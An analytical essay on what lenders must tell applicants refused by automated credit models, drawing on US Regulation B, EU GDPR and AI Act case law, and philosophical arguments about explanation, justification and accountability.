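Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The rule, as quoted in a bankers' forum thread, *reg b adverse action*, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. It isn't enough to cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

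This rules out the only decisive reason the bank could give applicant A, which is that her score of 3.0 was above the cut-off of 0. The bank has to tell her what produced the score, and it can cite only 115 adverse signals of equal weight.

### Four reasons out of 115

The CFPB, the federal bureau that regulates consumer lending, sets no fixed number of reasons a lender must give in its official commentary on the rule, but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". It also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender considered.

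Suppose the bank sends A an accurate notice that names four of the signals against her. Without those four signals, her score would have been 2.6, which means a 93% chance of default instead of 95%, and the bank would still have refused her. Even if all four had counted in her favour, the chance would have been 90%. Nothing in the model distinguishes these four from the other signals against her, so the bank could have sent any of 6,913,340 equally accurate notices.

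Applicant B's notice would list her bankruptcy, which was the decisive reason, and three of her hundred weak signals. It would look just like A's notice, so neither woman could tell from hers whether a single change would have got her the loan. The phrase "principal reasons" fits B's case, but in A's case either all 115 signals are principal reasons or none are.

The bank could do better by grouping signals. Suppose 40 of the signals against A and five of those in her favour concern her handling of existing debts. Together they added 3.5 to her score, and without them she would have had the loan. Her record with existing debts is then a decisive reason, although no single entry in it is. But the bank chooses the groups. If it had defined this one broadly enough to include 20 more of her favourable signals, the group would have added only 1.5 to her score and would not have been decisive.

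With an opaque network, the bank must first find out which factors the network relied on. It can't safely take them from a standard attribution method, because two such methods may rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Lenders that use complicated software still had to give reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it.

### Explanations under European law

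The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation, as Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the customer's data to the rating. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed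 the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A list of A's 200 signals and their weights would probably be too long to satisfy the Court, though A could check the addition in an evening. The bank could instead tell her that she would have had the loan if any 15 of the 115 adverse signals had pointed the other way. She would learn more about her refusal from that than from four named signals, and it is the kind of information the Court had in mind. The explanation can be this short only because the signals all have the same weight. With a deep network, the number of changes needed would depend on which entries changed.

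These rules cover decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an employee sign every refusal. The Court had already made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which people take part. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone's interests, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include most of those that assess creditworthiness. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk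 systems. "Main elements" raises the same difficulty for A as "principal reasons". The bank can more easily explain the system's role, for example by telling her that her score decided the outcome and that no employee looked at her file.

### Does she need the system's own reasons?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) imagine a judge who denies a prisoner parole. The judge's clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the clerk doesn't know whether the diploma mattered to the judge. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that pattern would have fitted the decisions equally well. Babic and Cohen think that methods such as LIME and SHAP work like the clerk, and they call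 the resulting explanations insincere.

Babic and Cohen argue that people need a decision's motivating reasons. For an algorithm, they take these to be roughly the features that causally connect to its prediction, which is much less than most philosophers of action would require. The credit model can supply all of A's signals as motivating reasons in this sense. Babic and Cohen recommend simple models of this sort unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. They also concede that a transparent rule with 10,000 inputs would no longer help applicants to plan. A's case suggests that even 200 inputs can be too many.

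Part of their charge of insincerity is too strong. They object that LIME fits a different simple model for each applicant, and compare this to someone who tells a man that they never date anyone under six feet tall and soon dates a man of five foot eight. But a network may respond differently to income at different income levels, so two applicants can receive different explanations that are both true of cases close to their own. The bank misleads them only if it presents either explanation as a general rule.

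The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has suggested that if a bank doesn't know why its program refused someone, it can offer any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who cites a lack of remorse whenever he gives a Black defendant a harsh sentence, but never considers remorse when the defendant is white. Each sentence may look justified, but the stated reason hides the judge's racism.

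*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) gives justification a much larger role than two of its authors had given it before. It argues that a good explanation requires motivating reasons, which post hoc methods are supposed to provide but can't. A justification requires only normative reasons, which people can work out by moral argument. The paper concludes that people affected by automated decisions, including decisions about loans, need a right to justification more than a right to explanation. In its example, a program places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. To justify this, someone would have to compare Tom's need and his chances of a successful transplant with those of other patients. Knowing how the program works might not help. If it were perfectly transparent but marked patients down for driving a red sports car, understanding it would make people trust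 it less.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, as long as nobody presents a justification as an account of what produced the decision. Even in 2023, Babic and Cohen thought the clerk should have admitted not knowing the judge's reason and said only that the decision was defensible.

Even without a decisive reason, the bank could justify refusing A by saying that she will very probably default, that its estimates at this level have proved accurate, and that a loan she can't repay would harm both her and the bank. But a justification often depends on facts about how the program reached its result. Babic and colleagues say that we may want to exclude Tom's race from the decision whatever the consequences, and we can confirm that it played no part only by finding out what the decision depended on. If a taste for French film is one of A's 115 signals, the bank has to defend using it,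 and so has to know that the program used it, though not whether it counted against her.

Taylor thinks even this knowledge may not be enough. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have been approved with a long loan history. She may still want to know why the length matters. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it is more common among the well-off, which would be less fair. Taylor argues that we value explanations because they help us judge fairness, control our own lives and prevent wider social harm, and that these aims sometimes require an explanation in terms of reasons. But an opaque system may no more have reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining, so asking for them may be a mistake.

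Engineers and managers can each answer part of the applicant's question, and neither answer requires the system to have reasons. The engineers can test whether loan history still predicts repayment among people of equal wealth. If it doesn't, the model has been using loan history as a stand-in for wealth. The managers can then say whether they are willing to refuse people on that basis, and why.

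Taylor's account also has trouble with A for a reason unrelated to opacity, since the credit model is transparent. On this account, a satisfactory explanation identifies factors without which the decision would have been different, and none of A's signals meets that test on its own.

Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of their reasons, but admits that it is unclear how well this would protect individuals' control over their lives. Outcome figures could show that the bank refuses too many people from one district, but they would not show that a clerk had entered someone else's missed payments in A's file.

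### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers think we can rely on an opaque system without explanations if it has proved reliable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses several versions of this view. London points out that medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it led doctors to choose less accurate systems. Durán and Jongsma require more than good test results. Their standard would exclude a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan argues that we can detect even discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without explaining the model.

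The comparison with medicine is weaker for loans. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A's interests and the bank's may differ. The bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so its track record comes from borrowers it accepted, who may differ from A in ways that matter.

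Buijsman adds that an accurate program doesn't guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the program's was different. In another, which involved 181 recruiters assessing job candidates, those with a highly accurate assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that counterfactuals and scores for each input have made little or no difference in such experiments, though explanations designed to make the program's answers easier to check have done better in a few.

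His other objection is that fair procedure requires letting people put their case, challenge the reasoning and plan their lives around rules they understand, even if explanations did not improve the results. A might accept that 95% of people with her score default and still want a chance to show that she belongs to the other 5%. The program's reliability supports the bank's general policy, but it doesn't give her that chance.

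Buijsman suggests letting opaque systems approve cases but not refuse them. At one health insurer, a program pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help and pay many of them. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can explain it. A bank could do the same with loans, but a loan officer can't weigh 200 weak signals in her head. She would probably rely on a handful, and her decisions would then match the credit model's output not much more often than a coin toss would. If the model is right about the risks, her refusals would be easier to explain partly because she had ignored most of the evidence. An automatic approval can also do more harm in lending than in insurance, since a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than if the bank had refused her.

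### Contesting the refusal

To contest the decision, A needs to know what is in her file and how it affected the result. Suppose 15 of the 115 adverse entries are mistakes and should have counted in her favour. Correcting them would get her the loan. But if the bank picks four of the 115 at random for its notice, there is a 57% chance that none of the four is a mistake. She could check the items in the notice, find them all correct and give up. She therefore needs access to the whole list, even if the notice is short.

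The bank should also tell her that no single entry was decisive. Lazar thinks explanations should show whether a slight change in the data would have reversed a decision. No single mistaken entry could have caused A's refusal. The applicant who scored only 0.1 has much more reason to check her file line by line, because one mistake could have led to her refusal.

An applicant may also accept that an entry is correct but deny that it should count. For example, she may have moved house recently, but only to look after her mother. To argue this, she needs the bank's normative reason for counting house moves, such as figures on how often people default after a recent move, and someone with the authority to make an exception. She doesn't need a reason of the system's own, because she is trying to persuade that person rather than the program.

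### Getting the loan next time

To improve her chances, she needs different information. Babic and Cohen illustrate this with an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their admission test scores and college grades. A simple model that explains the network well for average applicants fails for those with very high test scores. A student who scored 175 might conclude from the simple model that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4, and she could waste a year as a result.

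An accurate notice could mislead A just as badly. If she spends a year reversing the four signals it names, the bank will still refuse her. She needs to know which signals she can change, how much each one counts and how many changes would be enough. If she can reverse only 12 within a year, her score will fall to 0.6 and she still won't qualify. That news would be disappointing but useful, because she could try another lender.

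All this concerns what her score depends on, so again she doesn't need the system's own reasons. But she does need a commitment from people, because if the bank retrains its model in the spring, the changes she has made may no longer count for much. Only the bank can promise to assess her next application on the terms it gave her.

The bank might reply that applicants who know the weights will game the model. Lazar accepts that this sometimes justifies secrecy, though he thinks the public's representatives should still receive an explanation. The strength of the reply depends on the signal. Someone who starts paying her bills on time probably becomes a better risk, but someone who stops following fans of French film on social media does not. If the bank fears that applicants will change a signal without changing their risk, applicants may reasonably ask why it uses that signal.

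### Holding the bank to account

Lazar is concerned more with everyone who lives under the system than with the person refused. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and choices without their being able to do the same in return. He argues that even well-meant power threatens freedom and equality unless those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. The people they govern must be able to tell whether these conditions are met, and they can't if the powerful can't explain how they decide. Lazar compares this to a town that secretly appoints 100 litter wardens and keeps no record of their names. When a warden orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, nobody can tell whether the warden has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant it.

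On this view, bare justification isn't enough, because it shows only that a decision was acceptable, not how anyone reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. The public needs to know which rules and data the institution used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who made the choices, but it doesn't need a technical account of a network's internal workings. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It had used an income-averaging rule that it should not have used, and people could object to that rule without studying the software in detail.

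Lazar reserves his strictest demands for governing power, the power to set and enforce the rules by which an institution works. One bank among many hardly governs A, who can apply elsewhere. But if most banks bought their scores from the same company, its engineers would have a large say in who could borrow at all.

Motivating reasons, in the ordinary sense, matter most here, but they belong to people. Someone chose the labels for the training data, allowed film tastes into the file and set the cut-off at 0. The public can ask why, and an insincere answer would be serious, because a stated concern about risk might conceal a wish to exclude a group. Taylor allows that an automated system may have the reasons of the organisation that uses it "by proxy", but observes that organisations often hide their reasons too. Disclosure can remove this kind of opacity, unlike that of a deep network.

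In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that explaining an AI system's outputs to the people affected can do what giving reasons does in law. They identify four purposes of giving legal reasons: to improve decisions, to support fair procedure, to respect people as agents and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. The practice works largely by putting pressure on human decision-makers. A duty to publish reasons is likely to make a judge think more carefully, but it is not likely to have that effect on a program. They conclude that explanations of an AI system's outputs achieve only the last purpose, which is dangerous if they persuade people to accept decisions they should challenge.

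This is a good objection to letters that software writes and no employee reads. It is weaker against a legal duty on the bank, because the bank's managers can feel pressure that a program can't. Managers who knew they would have to tell customers that French film had counted against them might remove that signal before using the model. But a notice with only four reasons relieves much of that pressure. Since A's adverse signals all weigh the same, the bank could leave French film out of her notice, and that of every applicant like her, without stating a false reason. To prevent this, a regulator would need the full list of signals and their weights.
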